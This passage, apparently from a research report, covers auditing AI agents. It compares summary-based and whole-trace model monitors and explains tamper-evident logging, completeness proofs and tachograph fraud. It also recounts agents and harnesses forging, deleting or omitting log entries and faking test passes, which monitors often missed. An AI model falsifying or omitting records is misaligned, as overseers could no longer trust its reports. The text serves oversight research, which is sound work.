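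Most of the .777 result comes from one rule, the ban on emailing people the user had not mentioned. On that rule, the model reading the summary scored .840, compared with .591 for the same model reading the whole trace and .630 for the larger one. On the three other rules in that group, the summary gave little or no advantage. The summary therefore helped a small model mainly with one task, comparing recipients with a request. This is useful for auditing email agents, but it is too narrow to show that the model reading the summary is better at combining facts in general.

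Length appears to be part of the reason a model does better with less information. When the reader was given the full action log along with the summary, its score on these rules fell from .777 to .691. Asking the 12B model to list the relevant actions before deciding raised its whole-trace score from .706 to .758. The study then found no significant difference between the whole trace and the summary, but each check of the whole trace still required the model to read about 30,000 tokens instead of 2,100.

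The wording of the question also mattered, and an auditor can change it at no extra cost. The original scoring instructions mixed in whether an action looked unauthorised. When the researchers asked only whether the agent had broken the stated rule, the summary reader's score rose to .857 and the whole-trace readers' scores to about .76.

The whole-trace readers did worse when a rule left out the tool names. The 12B model's whole-trace score on τ²-bench fell from .971 to .816, while the summary reader's scores changed by less than .02. The larger model detected no breaches of one plainly worded ban on cancelling shop orders. It gave all 152 shop traces the lowest suspicion score, although the agent had cancelled an order in 22 of them.

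When a small edit to a rule reversed the correct verdict, the summary reader judged both versions correctly in 88% of pairs. With the whole trace, the 12B model did so in 60% of pairs and the 31B model in 92%.

### What it costs

Writing a summary requires reading the whole trace once, so checking a single rule uses slightly more tokens with a summary than without. On SHADE-Arena, one check used about 34,000 tokens with a summary and 30,000 without. Each additional rule used about 2,100 tokens instead of 30,000. Eight separate checks used 45,000–50,000 tokens with summaries and about five times as many (240,000) without. On τ-bench's shorter traces, summaries cut the tokens used for seven checks by about half.

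The saving depends on the rules arriving one at a time, because an auditor who has the full list at the start can put them all in one request. When Nagarajan and colleagues did this with ten rules about calendar tasks, summaries and whole traces cost about the same and were about equally accurate.

### From a score to a verdict

An auditor can't tell from an AUC of .777 how many breaches a reader would miss. Nagarajan and colleagues also set each reader's threshold so that it flagged at most 10% of compliant traces in one half of the data, then applied that threshold to the other half. On the SHADE-Arena rules that combine several facts, the summary reader caught 60% of breaches, the larger model with the whole trace 45%, and the 12B model with the whole trace 6%. Where breaches are rare, most of the traces that even the summary reader flags could be false alarms.

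The readers' own yes-or-no verdicts were worse in some cases. Agents broke the rule about unmentioned recipients in 93 of the 300 SHADE-Arena traces. The summary reader missed 20 of those breaches and the larger model missed 69. The 12B model, which read the whole trace, missed only 6, but it also flagged 198 of the 207 compliant traces. It labeled 160 of those "violation" while giving them the lowest possible suspicion score.

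Traces that never trigger a rule can distort these scores, so Nagarajan and colleagues repeated the recipient comparison on the 122 traces that used an email-sending tool. The summary still scored higher than the whole trace, though its lead narrowed from .249 to .205.

SHADE-Arena's spending rule is much weaker evidence because only 31 traces involved a payment tool, and agents broke the $100 limit in 28 of them. In the other three, the agent could pay and stayed within the limit. On τ-bench, the larger model's score on the spending rule rose from .810 to .940 when the comparison included only traces with a completed charge or refund.

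### What the summaries left out

A model can't find a breach in a summary that omits the evidence for it. Nagarajan and colleagues checked 611 successful actions that had a recipient, an amount or a file. Prose summaries kept that detail with the action 71% of the time, compared with 30% for summaries that the same model wrote under seven fixed headings. One summary with fixed headings reduced ten purchases to a single line and left out the amount needed to check a spending rule.

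The summaries did worst on computer-use tasks, where much of the evidence is in files and command outputs. On 159 such traces, checked against one fixed policy, the same model scored .770 when reading summaries and .896 when reading whole traces. File contents and command outputs made up 14,000–15,000 of the roughly 17,000 tokens in a trace, and a short summary cannot hold much of that.

Summaries also lost evidence about what messages said. On two rules that required judgement, one on sharing private information and one on transactions or data sharing the user had not requested, the summary reader scored .127 lower than the whole-trace reader. A script cannot check rules like these or the hospital's ban on identifying staff or patients. The auditor therefore has the most reason to use a model on them, but a short summary is a poor basis for judging them.

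Summaries that left out who acted caused a third kind of error. In τ²-bench, customers can change settings on their own phones. Fourteen prose summaries mentioned that roaming had been switched on or off, but not that the customer had done it. The reader wrongly flagged the agent for breaking a ban on enabling roaming in 12 of those 14 cases, and in none of the other 247 compliant traces.

The DSSAD's fixed list of events has a similar weakness, but an agent's operator can avoid the problem by keeping the full traces as well as the summaries. Nagarajan and colleagues recommend keeping both and having a person review the original trace before any decision with serious consequences.

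### Where scripts did better

If a log records the arguments of each tool call, a script can extract most of the evidence needed to check single-action rules. On τ-bench, a model that read the script's extracted list scored .963 on these rules, ahead of every other method, and used only about 3,000 tokens for seven checks. This method also came first on τ²-bench. The τ-bench comparison is somewhat unfair because the script could read tool calls that were missing from half the traces given to the other readers. On τ-bench's rules that combine several facts, the method scored .496, no better than guessing.

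A script that returns the verdict itself would do better still. The researchers' labelling scripts match the correct verdicts perfectly because the scripts defined those verdicts. For nearly all the rules in this study, an auditor with the full logs could write a similar script and would not need a model to read anything. Nagarajan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their method with turning each rule into code once. The case for summaries is strongest when there are too many new rules to program in the time available, or when the logs are too untidy for a script.

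Scripts make mistakes too. The study's first τ-bench labelling script matched tool calls to results by ID number, but most traces reused those numbers, so it paired some completed actions with unrelated results. Correcting this raised the number of spending breaches found from 64 to 79. Another script treated a booking through JFK airport as one the user had not requested, because the user had said "New York". The researchers dropped that rule and a similar one because both were ambiguously worded.

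Bengio and colleagues describe Anthropic's guidance on evaluating agents, which sensibly recommends fixed checks where possible, a model where necessary, and a person where the result needs further validation. For a firm's outgoing email, the P-7 script could check every message, a model could read only the messages where a rule depends on meaning, and a person could review whatever the model flags.

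### The right result by the wrong procedure

All three methods examine what the agent did along the way, whereas many agent benchmarks mainly check the result. In τ-bench, for example, the grader compares the database at the end of a conversation with the one the correct actions would have produced, and checks that the agent gave the customer any required information.

Checking the final database, as τ-bench does, is a reasonable way to measure whether an agent completed its task, and it can catch some breaches of conditional rules. If the airline's policy forbids refunds on a certain ticket and the agent issues one anyway, the refund shows up in the database. But τ-bench's policies also tell the agent to list the details of a change and get the customer's explicit consent before making it. Suppose a customer asks about cancelling a flight, and the agent cancels it without waiting for a "yes".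 If the customer did want to cancel, the final database is the same as if the agent had asked first, so the grader passes the agent despite the breach.

P-7 has the same structure. An invoice that arrives at the right address looks the same whether Rosa approved it eleven seconds before it was sent or ten minutes after. Checking the result also misses an agent that reads a customer's file without permission, because reading doesn't change the database.

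Steps that each comply with a rule can break it together, so an auditor has to test the whole run, and sometimes several runs with the same customer. For example, if an agent may refund a customer no more than $100 without approval, three refunds of $40 each pass individually but exceed the limit when added up to $120.

### How often agents obey

In the telecom traces from Nagarajan and colleagues' study, 193 of 300 runs broke a ban on transferring the customer to a human, and 93 broke a ban on adding extra mobile data. The researchers wrote these rules after the runs had ended, so the agents had never received them. Transferring the customer may often have been the right decision. The counts are therefore the number of breaches the readers had to find, and they don't measure how disobedient the agents were.

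The agents in the customer-service traces also ran on models that are old by the standards of late 2026, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024 and o4-mini from 2025. The test of a simulated flight-booking agent described earlier is more recent, and that agent did receive the rules, but its results don't show how often the agent obeyed when a rule was triggered.

The τ-bench traces could supply such a share for one rule, at least for the older models. Of the 148 airline runs in the sample, 46 included a completed cancellation, which required the agent to get the customer's consent first. An auditor could read those 46 conversations, count the ones in which the customer agreed before the agent cancelled, and divide by 46. To measure a current agent, the auditor would need new traces from that agent under the same rule.

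## How are records protected against later changes?

An auditor may read an agent's trace months after the events it records, and anyone with access to the log could have edited it in the meantime. A record has integrity if nobody has changed it since the system wrote it. Cryptography can establish integrity with little computation, but an unchanged record can still be false or incomplete.

An intruder, someone who works for the operator, or the agent itself might change a log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites the investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. The investigators documented attempts to forge, edit or delete evidence in the transcripts, and a few successful demonstrations of faked tool calls.

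### Fingerprints and chains

A cryptographic hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 always produces 32 bytes, whether the input is one email or a year of video. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one character gives a completely different fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. Anyone who keeps a log's fingerprint can therefore check later whether the log has changed.

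In a hash chain, each entry also contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. Here is an invented log of four entries, with fingerprints shortened to four characters. A checking program calculates the last column from the rest of the row, and the log doesn't store it.

| Entry | Event | Previous entry's fingerprint | This entry's fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:20 Rosa approves sending the invoice to Dana | 0000 | a91f |
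| 2 | 09:14:31 Agent emails the invoice to Dana | a91f | 3c07 |
| 3 | 09:16:02 Agent emails the invoice to a press address | 3c07 | e58b |
| 4 | 09:16:40 Agent tells Rosa it has finished | e58b | 72d4 |

Entry 3 breaks policy P-7, because Rosa approved only the email to Dana. Suppose someone tries to hide this by changing the press address to Dana's. The fingerprint of entry 3 becomes, say, 0b66, but entry 4 still contains the old fingerprint, e58b, so the program reports a mismatch. If they delete entry 3 instead, entry 4 follows entry 2, whose fingerprint is 3c07, not e58b, so the program again reports a mismatch. The program also detects a swap of entries 2 and 3, because entry 3 contains 3c07 but now follows entry 1, whose fingerprint is a91f.

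The last entry has no such protection, because no later entry contains its fingerprint. Someone can also cut entries from the end of the log. If they delete entries 3 and 4, the two remaining entries still match and the record of the breach is gone. *BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026), a paper on a screening tool for AI-planned genome edits, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is always a valid chain, so a truncated log looks the same as a short one.

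Anyone who controls the whole log has an even easier option, which is to change entry 3, put 0b66 into entry 4, and recalculate every later fingerprint with the public hash function. Adding a secret key stops people who don't have the key, but the operator usually has both the key and the log. A chain that stays on the operator's servers therefore gives an auditor much less protection against the operator than it gives the operator against outsiders.

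Someone outside the operator can detect these changes by keeping the latest fingerprint and the number of entries, in this case 72d4 and 4. A shortened or recalculated log will not match them.

### Proving that one entry belongs

An auditor who has only the latest fingerprint and wants to check one early entry has to work through everything after it. A Merkle tree makes this check much shorter. A program pairs the fingerprints of neighbouring entries and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until a single fingerprint, the root, remains. With 1,024 entries, the first round leaves 512 fingerprints, the second leaves 256, and the tenth leaves the root.

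To prove that entry 3 belongs to the four-entry log, the operator supplies entry 3, the fingerprint of entry 4, and the combined fingerprint of entries 1 and 2. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with entry 4's fingerprint, combines that with the fingerprint of entries 1 and 2, and checks that the final result equals the root. The proof needs one fingerprint per round, which means ten fingerprints (320 bytes) for 1,024 entries and twenty for about a million.

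### Who holds the root

Anchoring means depositing a root or other fingerprint of the log with an outside party. The log cannot be read from this fingerprint, so the operator does not need to trust the outside party with its data. How much the auditor has to trust that party depends on the anchoring method.

| Method | Whom or what the auditor must trust |
|---|---|
| Timestamping service, which signs the fingerprint together with the time | The company running the service, which could backdate a signature |
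| Transparency log, a public list to which entries can only be added | The log's operator, and anyone who watches it for inconsistencies |
| Write-once storage, such as a disk that nobody can overwrite | Whoever keeps the disk, since they could replace or "lose" it |
| Public blockchain | No single company, but the network must keep running and not reverse its records |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) argues that only a public blockchain lets two organisations settle a dispute if they never agreed on a neutral party. That could matter when one company's agent delegates work to another's and something goes wrong. A regulator needs a blockchain less, because it can name a timestamping service in advance or collect the fingerprints itself. The paper accepts that a timestamping service or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for parties who have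 already agreed on an auditor. Even on a blockchain, the operator has to announce separately which account belongs to its recorder.

As Brömme explains, an anchor proves that a record existed in a particular form no later than the time of anchoring. It doesn't prove when the recorded event happened, so an operator that anchors its log once a day could discover an unapproved email at noon, insert an approval backdated to nine that morning, and anchor the altered log that evening. Auditors should therefore ask how often the operator anchors its log, and someone needs to notice when an anchor is late.

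### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues built a recorder that combines all these layers. Each event has eight fields:

- the action the model proposed
- what the automatic policy checks decided
- who approved it
- the command that actually ran
- what changed as a result
- the documents and environment the agent was using
- the versions of the code
- any other agent that delegated the task

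The recorder stores the proposed and executed actions in separate fields, so an auditor can check whether the harness ran what the person approved. Bengio and colleagues want developers to log the model's reasoning, but the recorder leaves it out, partly because of privacy and because some model providers may forbid logging it.

The recorder groups events into batches, normally of 100, and builds a Merkle tree for each. It then links the batches:

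Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function, Mₜ is the Merkle root of batch t, Rₜ₋₁ is the value for the previous batch, and ‖ means concatenation. The recorder anchors only Rₜ on a blockchain, with a pointer to the previous value. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next batch's value no longer matches the remaining records.

The researchers tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 events in four ways, at ten positions each. A fork means keeping two versions of the log and showing each to different people. The table gives the share of attempts that each version of the system detected.

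| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 90% reflects the test's design. The chain missed only changes to the last event, which was one of ten positions, so a person who deliberately altered that event would go undetected every time. The simulated tampering also left the later fingerprints unchanged. If it had recalculated them, the chain alone would have caught nothing, and someone who controls the machine could also rebuild an unanchored Merkle tree. For an audit of the operator, only the last column offers much reassurance.

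Protecting records can require little time, storage, or money. The full recorder took a median of about 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Closing a batch took around 30 milliseconds. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At one event per second, a batch of 100 leaves up to 100 seconds in which someone could still rewrite events. Batches of 10 cut that to 10 seconds but raise the cost on the cheaper network to about $23.

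The fixed fields also made the log easier to search. In one simulated incident, a text search of the plain log for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the recorder's policy field returned just that event.

Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of the design. The recorder protects the events that reach it, but it has no record of actions that bypass it.

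### Entries written after a break-in

A log entry can also be false when it is first written. Schneier and Kelsey explain in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that once attackers control a machine, they can make it log whatever they want, and no cryptographic method can guarantee that entries written after that are true. The Agent Flight Recorder has the same limit.

A logging machine can protect its existing entries from an attacker who later takes control of it. The machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry, it uses the current key to calculate a check code, then replaces the key with the key's own hash and erases the old key. An attacker who arrives after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501. Since nobody can run a hash backwards, the attacker can't recover the earlier keys or forge entries 1 to 500.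 The attacker can still delete them, but the trusted machine will detect the deletion when it next receives the log. Preventing deletion altogether requires something physical, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout.

This design assumes that the machine was trustworthy at the start. If the operator is the suspect, it could have written false entries from the beginning, because it always controlled the machine. Frequent anchoring still makes cheating harder, because the operator must commit to a version of events before it knows which events anyone will investigate. Instead of inventing an approval after a complaint about the press email, it would have to falsify approvals as it went along and keep them consistent with records it doesn't control, such as those of an outside mail gateway.

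A log is easier to protect from the agent than from its administrator, because the operator can keep the log on a machine the agent can't reach. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that approves or refuses each tool call and adds the decision to a hash chain. The gateway runs on a separate host, and the agent has no credentials for it. The gateway's administrator could still alter the log, and Kodathala notes that only an outside anchor would expose a rewrite of the whole log.

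### Opening some entries and erasing others

A full log could contain customers' data and trade secrets, so an operator may have good reasons not to hand it over. The Agent Flight Recorder's chain and tree therefore hold only a short record of each event, with the time, the tool's name and a fingerprint of the full content. The recorder can encrypt the content separately, with a different key for each event.

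If an auditor wants three events out of a thousand, the operator supplies a key and a Merkle proof for each. The auditor decrypts each event, checks that its fingerprint matches the short record, and follows the proof up to the anchored value. These keys can't decrypt any other events. However, the recorder derives the keys for each batch from a single batch key, so a court order for that key would expose the whole batch.

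The auditor should choose which events to open, because an operator could choose to open only the approved emails, which can never reveal a breach. The tool names stay readable, so the auditor can count every "send email" record and ask for all of them or a random sample. The recipient is encrypted, so the auditor has to open an email to learn whether it triggered P-7. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, a reader requests entries by type, and the trusted machine, not the operator, decides which keys to issue.

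The same separation helps when data-protection law requires a firm to erase someone's personal data. Deleting an entry would break the chain, but the chain depends only on the fingerprint of the content. Kodathala's gateway therefore wipes the encrypted content of old entries but keeps the entries themselves, so the chain still passes verification. It also adds a new entry to record the wipe.

In the Agent Flight Recorder, an operator who destroys one event's key also has to destroy or replace the batch key, because anyone with the batch key can recalculate the event's key. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this satisfies EU privacy law. Compliance may depend on what the remaining records reveal. For example, a bare fingerprint of an email address is weak protection, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match.

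Erasure also limits later audits. If the firm erases the content of entry 3, an auditor can still confirm that the agent sent an email at 09:16:02, but not to whom. Unless another record names the recipient, the auditor cannot determine whether that email complied with P-7.

### A perfect record of a false reading

A hash chain protects a reading only after it enters the log. If a car's software misreads a school bus's lights, or a remote worker wrongly answers "No" when asked about them, the chain will preserve the mistake.

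Europe has decades of experience protecting such records in lorries. EU law limits drivers' hours with conditional rules, such as a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving, and a device called a tachograph records the evidence of compliance. Digital tachographs have been compulsory in new vehicles since May 2006. A motion sensor at the gearbox sends an encrypted signal to a unit in the cab, which stores the driver's hours in its memory and on the driver's personal card. An approved workshop seals the equipment.

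Many drivers interfered with the sensor rather than the encryption. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011), numerous police forces had found magnets and purpose-built devices that altered the sensor's signal. These devices can make the tachograph record that a driver is resting while the lorry is on the motorway, and the false record is then stored securely. European police and inspection bodies informally estimated that the devices accounted for about 30% of tachograph offences.

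The seals didn't solve this because there was no common European standard for them, fakes were easy to buy online, and some workshops were dishonest or careless. By the same informal estimate, misuse of driver cards, such as driving on a colleague's card, made up roughly another 40% of tachograph fraud. The recorded hours may then be accurate but belong to the wrong person, a problem similar to an agent's log that leaves out who acted.

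The newer "smart" tachograph, required in new vehicles since June 2019, checks the motion sensor against satellite positioning and records any conflict. Inside GNSS's *Speed Verification in the Smart Tachograph* describes tests with three vehicles and concludes that an attacker would have to forge both signals at once, which is quite difficult. The second signal is an improvement, but the driver controls the vehicle that carries both instruments.

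Tachograph fraud still occurs. In November 2026, Newpost's *Συνελήφθη οδηγός φορτηγού στην Ελευσίνα για επέμβαση στον ταχογράφο* (2026) reported the arrest of a lorry driver in Elefsina, Greece, who had fitted a magnet to defeat the motion sensor. French police stopped a lorry that had travelled 634 km while its tachograph recorded 301, according to trans.info's *This lorry drove 634 km while tachograph showed only 301*. The driver admitted using a remote control to hide driving time. At 80 km/h, the missing 333 km is more than four hours of driving. The officers found the fraud by comparing the tachograph's distance with the distance the lorry had covered. Checking the integrity of the stored data would not have revealed it.

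Tachographs work as well as they do partly because so many people check them. Authorities checked 111.7 million driver working days in 2021 and 2022, or 4.7% of the total, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024). About half of those checks took place at the roadside, where officers can inspect the vehicle as well as its data.

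Dutch inspectors also test the workshops that calibrate tachographs. Immediately after a calibration, an inspector may ask the workshop to repeat it, then compare the two results. In its 2011 assessment, the Commission judged this more effective than an ordinary audit. An inspector could test a robotaxi in a similar way by parking a school bus in its path with the red lights flashing, then checking whether the car's log records the lights as on.

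## How can an auditor find out what a log left out?

A hash chain can show that nobody has changed a log, but not that the log includes every relevant event. If an event was never logged, the chain still links the entries before and after it without a break.

A log can have gaps even when nobody has been dishonest. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested a service that allows or refuses each of an agent's tool calls and adds every decision to a hash chain. As a control, Shaw set the database to confirm each entry before saving it to disk, then crashed it in five runs. The database lost seven decisions that the service had already sent out, but every chain still verified.

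A log entry can also lack details an auditor needs. Nian and colleagues therefore measure coverage (the share of relevant actions that appear in the log) separately from fidelity (whether the log has enough detail to reconstruct each one). A log that listed every database query but omitted what the agent asked for would score well on coverage and badly on fidelity.

Zhao points out that financial auditors make a similar distinction. They test whether a recorded payment happened by starting from the entry in the books and looking for outside evidence. To test whether the books are complete, they start from outside evidence, such as a supplier's confirmation, and look for the entry. An auditor who starts only from a log's entries will not find events that the log left out.

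### Two histories, one log

The earlier email example is the core of a proof by Zhao. In one history, the agent sent emails a and b, both with valid approval. In another, it also sent email c without approval. The log lists only a and b in both histories, but the claim that every email had approval is true only in the first.

A rule that uses only this log must return the same verdict for both histories. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent c, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it did not, so a sound rule (one that never returns either verdict wrongly) can only return "undecidable". Signing the log or depositing its fingerprint with an outside party doesn't help, because both cover only the entries that the operator submitted.

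The same reasoning applies to vehicles. A fleet log that lists nine school buses with flashing lights, all handled correctly, would look the same if a car had also driven past a tenth without recognising it.

### Testing the assumptions

Zhao's proof relies on three assumptions. First, the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may leave actions out of its records but never records an action it did not take. Second, independent systems, such as a mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter those records. Third, an approval from a signed-in account came from the account's holder.

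The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is unrealistic, because software can write false entries as easily as it can omit true ones. Dropping the assumption makes the log less informative, because more histories could then have produced the same entries. It also slightly weakens a finding of "contradicted" that relies on the agent's own log, but operators have little reason to invent breaches of their own rules.

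Whether a log's writer is independent depends on who is auditing whom. In Zhao's example, the firm's identity team exports the authorization server's log and its IT department exports the gateway's. That may satisfy an internal auditor who is checking the team behind the agent. But when a regulator audits the whole firm, all three logs come from the audited party, which could have removed email c from each of them. The regulator would need a record from outside the firm, such as one from the recipient's mail server.

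The assumption about accounts fails whenever colleagues share a password or someone leaves a screen unlocked.

The proof also sets a strict standard, because a sound rule can never be wrong. An auditor willing to accept a small risk of error could conclude more, but would need some idea of how much the log omits, which can't be learned from the log itself. An auditor could also rule out a hidden breach without a second record, such as a gateway log, if the firm proved that the agent had no way to send email in March.

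### One claim in five states of evidence

Zhao works through the March claim about policy P-7, the imaginary firm's email-approval rule. The records were invented for teaching, and no agent was run. Each row of the table shows a different state of the evidence.

| State | Agent's log | Authorization server's log | Mail gateway's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None, only the agent's settings | None | None | March claim undecidable |
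| B | Email tx-19 names grant g-5531 | A person approved that grant at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and file | Delivered at 10:02:15, with matching recipient and file | This email met P-7 |
| C | Email tx-23 has a click in the chat window but no grant | Complete, with no grant for this email | Delivered to a press address | This email broke P-7, so the March claim is contradicted |
| D | Email tx-31 has no grant and no reference number | Lost for that hour | Does not record approvals | This email undecidable |
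| E | Three emails, with a valid signature and hash chain | No grant for a fourth email | Four emails from the agent's account | Fourth email undecidable |

In state A, the settings include an approval step and let the agent email any domain. They show what the agent could do and what should have happened, but not what it sent.

An email passes only in State B, where records from three separate writers match. The gateway calculates the attachment's fingerprint itself instead of copying the agent's, so if the agent approved one file and sent another, the fingerprints would differ. To support the claim about March, the auditor would also have to match every other delivery in the same way.

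The auditor finds no grant in either state C or state D, but the authorization server's log is complete only in state C. An auditor who reported a breach in state D would be assuming that no grant was issued because the log doesn't show one.

The auditor finds the omission in state E by comparing email counts. The agent's log lists three emails and has a valid signature, so the auditor couldn't detect the omission from that log alone. The gateway's record includes a fourth email, but the auditor can't tell from it why that email is missing from the agent's log. The agent may have sent it by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. To find out, the auditor needs another record, such as a list of which programs connected to the gateway.

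Zhao has not tested the method on a real deployment, but suggests doing so by planting known breaches, deleting some of the records, re-signing the shortened log and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

### A click and an approval

The click in state C came from the agent's own interface, so the system under audit produced the evidence that it had approval. Zhao proves that such evidence can never support the claim, because the independent records would look the same if nobody had approved anything.

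The log may also record a click without recording what it approved. Suppose Rosa clicks "yes" when the agent asks whether to send the invoice to Dana, but the agent then attaches the firm's payroll file instead. A log that stores only the click would look the same if the agent had sent the invoice. A grant under P-7 specifies the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, so it would not cover the payroll file.

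Draft guidance at the IETF (2026), which develops internet standards, describes how an agent can get a user's approval through an authorization server. The agent asks the server for permission, and the server contacts the user directly, for example with a notification on their phone. The user approves the request there, without giving the agent any credentials.

The guidance also describes tokens that work for one transaction only. If someone changes the amount of a payment after approval, the token no longer authorises it. Another draft at the IETF proposes a signed record of the exact bytes of the approved request, made before the agent sends it, and a second record of what the agent sent. An auditor could then compare the two.

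None of this is a finished standard. An IETF working group adopted the main draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), and replaced it with the group's own version in September 2026.

Even an exact grant doesn't show that the person understood what they were approving. Asking for approval of every action may encourage people to click without reading, so Zhao prefers the batch approvals that P-7 allows. An auditor can still check each email against the approved batch.

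### What agent frameworks keep

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, most of them for coding. None keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an append-only log, but the framework itself writes the log and, in one case, also calculates the checksum that protects it. The other thirteen have no such log.

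A language model did the reading and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company gave the same verdict in fifteen of the sixteen cases and also found no framework with such a record. People checked a sample of the models' other findings but not this one. The study did not cover products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

The researchers then tested whether a hash chain would expose a harness that falsified its log as it ran. They added a chain to a coding tool called aider and altered the tool's logging. In 14 runs, the tool omitted the model's reply from the log, and in 14 others, it added a false report that all the tests had passed. The chain verified in all 28 runs, so it did not expose the falsified logs.

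Another harness, SWE-agent, lost information without any interference. It accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends more, SWE-agent rejects them all, prompts the model to send just one, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the logs omitted 37 of 412 tool calls, spread over 19 runs, but each log looked complete and orderly.

The refused calls did not run, so omitting them from the logs would not hide an email that was sent, but it could hide the trigger of another rule. If a policy required the agent to consult a person whenever the harness refused a command, an auditor using these logs would count every run as compliant because the logs contain no refusals.

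Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered logs with records kept outside the harness and found 33 that would mislead a reader. Nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent.

### Can a careful reader notice the gap?

Readers can often tell from an agent's log what fault it was asked to fix. Three language models read logs from five harnesses working on fourteen coding tasks, and they identified the fault in 91%, 81% and 74% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code. Five people read one log per task, and a majority of them identified the fault in 11 of the 14 tasks.

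Detecting a false log was much harder. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 logs, by removing an item, rewriting one or adding one that never happened. They then asked readers whether anyone had altered the log, without showing them the original.

| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
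| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 performed best overall, detecting about half of the alterations. Gemini detected more but also flagged two in five unaltered logs as suspicious. The twenty human participants detected fewer alterations than any of the models.

Before the test, the researchers kept fixing their method for altering logs until Claude Sonnet 5 could no longer reliably pick the altered log from a pair, so cruder edits would be easier to notice. Newer models might also be better at detecting rewritten or invented entries, which can be inconsistent with the rest of the log, but a clean omission may leave no inconsistency to find.

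In the aider runs, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek were asked directly whether each log was a faithful account. Claude rejected 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones. Neither could tell an omission from an honest log. Claude flagged all 14 logs with the invented test report. DeepSeek flagged 11 of 14, the same number it had rejected among the honest logs, so it could not detect the invention either.

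The models also overestimated the strength of their evidence. They had to quote the passages behind their answers and label each as either the agent's own words or firmer evidence, such as command output. Claude labeled 87% of its quotations as firmer evidence, but only 69% belonged in that group. For Gemini the figures were 96% and 41%, and for DeepSeek 94% and 48%. An auditor who uses a model to read logs should therefore not rely on the model's own assessment of how well supported its findings are.

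### Comparing two records in both directions

Dai and colleagues propose a second record, which they call a ledger. A harness has to communicate with the model and has to act on its environment, so the ledger captures events at those two boundaries:

1. A separate program passes messages between the harness and the model and saves every request and reply.
2. Another monitor records every process that starts on the machine, whether it succeeded or failed, and every file that changes.
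3. Both write to a ledger that the harness cannot alter. A hash chain links the entries, and a public service timestamps the latest one.
4. After the run, a script splits the harness's log into small units, such as one piece of text from the model, the details of one tool call or the output of one command.
5. The script looks for each of the ledger's units in the log. If one is missing, the harness left it out.
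6. The script then looks for each of the log's units in the ledger. If one is missing there, the harness invented or changed it. The study calls this step the reverse check.

For example, if the ledger contains the model's command to email a file to a press address but the agent's log does not, the auditor can find the omission in step 5. If the log attributes a message to the model that it never sent, the auditor can find that in step 6. A firm's mail gateway can serve as part of the environment boundary because it records outgoing email regardless of what the agent's log contains.

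The environment side is necessary because a harness can send the same false information to the model and the log. In one experiment, the researchers altered a harness so that it changed failed test results into passes before either the model or the log received them. Comparing the model's messages with the log would not have revealed the change, but the monitor on the machine had recorded that the test process failed. The monitor's records exposed the change in all 11 runs where the harness altered a failed result, and the monitor raised no alarm in 14 runs where results were reported accurately.

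### How well the comparison worked

An auditor usually has one log, has never seen a clean copy of it, and should use rules fixed in advance. Dai and colleagues tested the comparison under those conditions on two sets of logs.

| Set of logs | Removed items found | Rewritten items found | Invented items found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out logs, five formats | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 109 of 115 |
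| Later logs, three formats | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 64 of 66 |

The reverse check needs a list of exemptions because a harness may legitimately write some text that never crosses either boundary. With only the exemptions that the researchers had named beforehand, the check wrongly flagged 37 of 115 clean held-out logs, about a third. With the full list, it flagged 1. But the researchers wrote part of that list after reading these logs, so the lower figure does not show how the check would perform on a new log.

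The later set was a fairer test because the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before any of those logs existed. The reverse check flagged none of the 84 clean logs. The search for omissions flagged 15 of them, but those had real gaps where SWE-agent had dropped tool calls.

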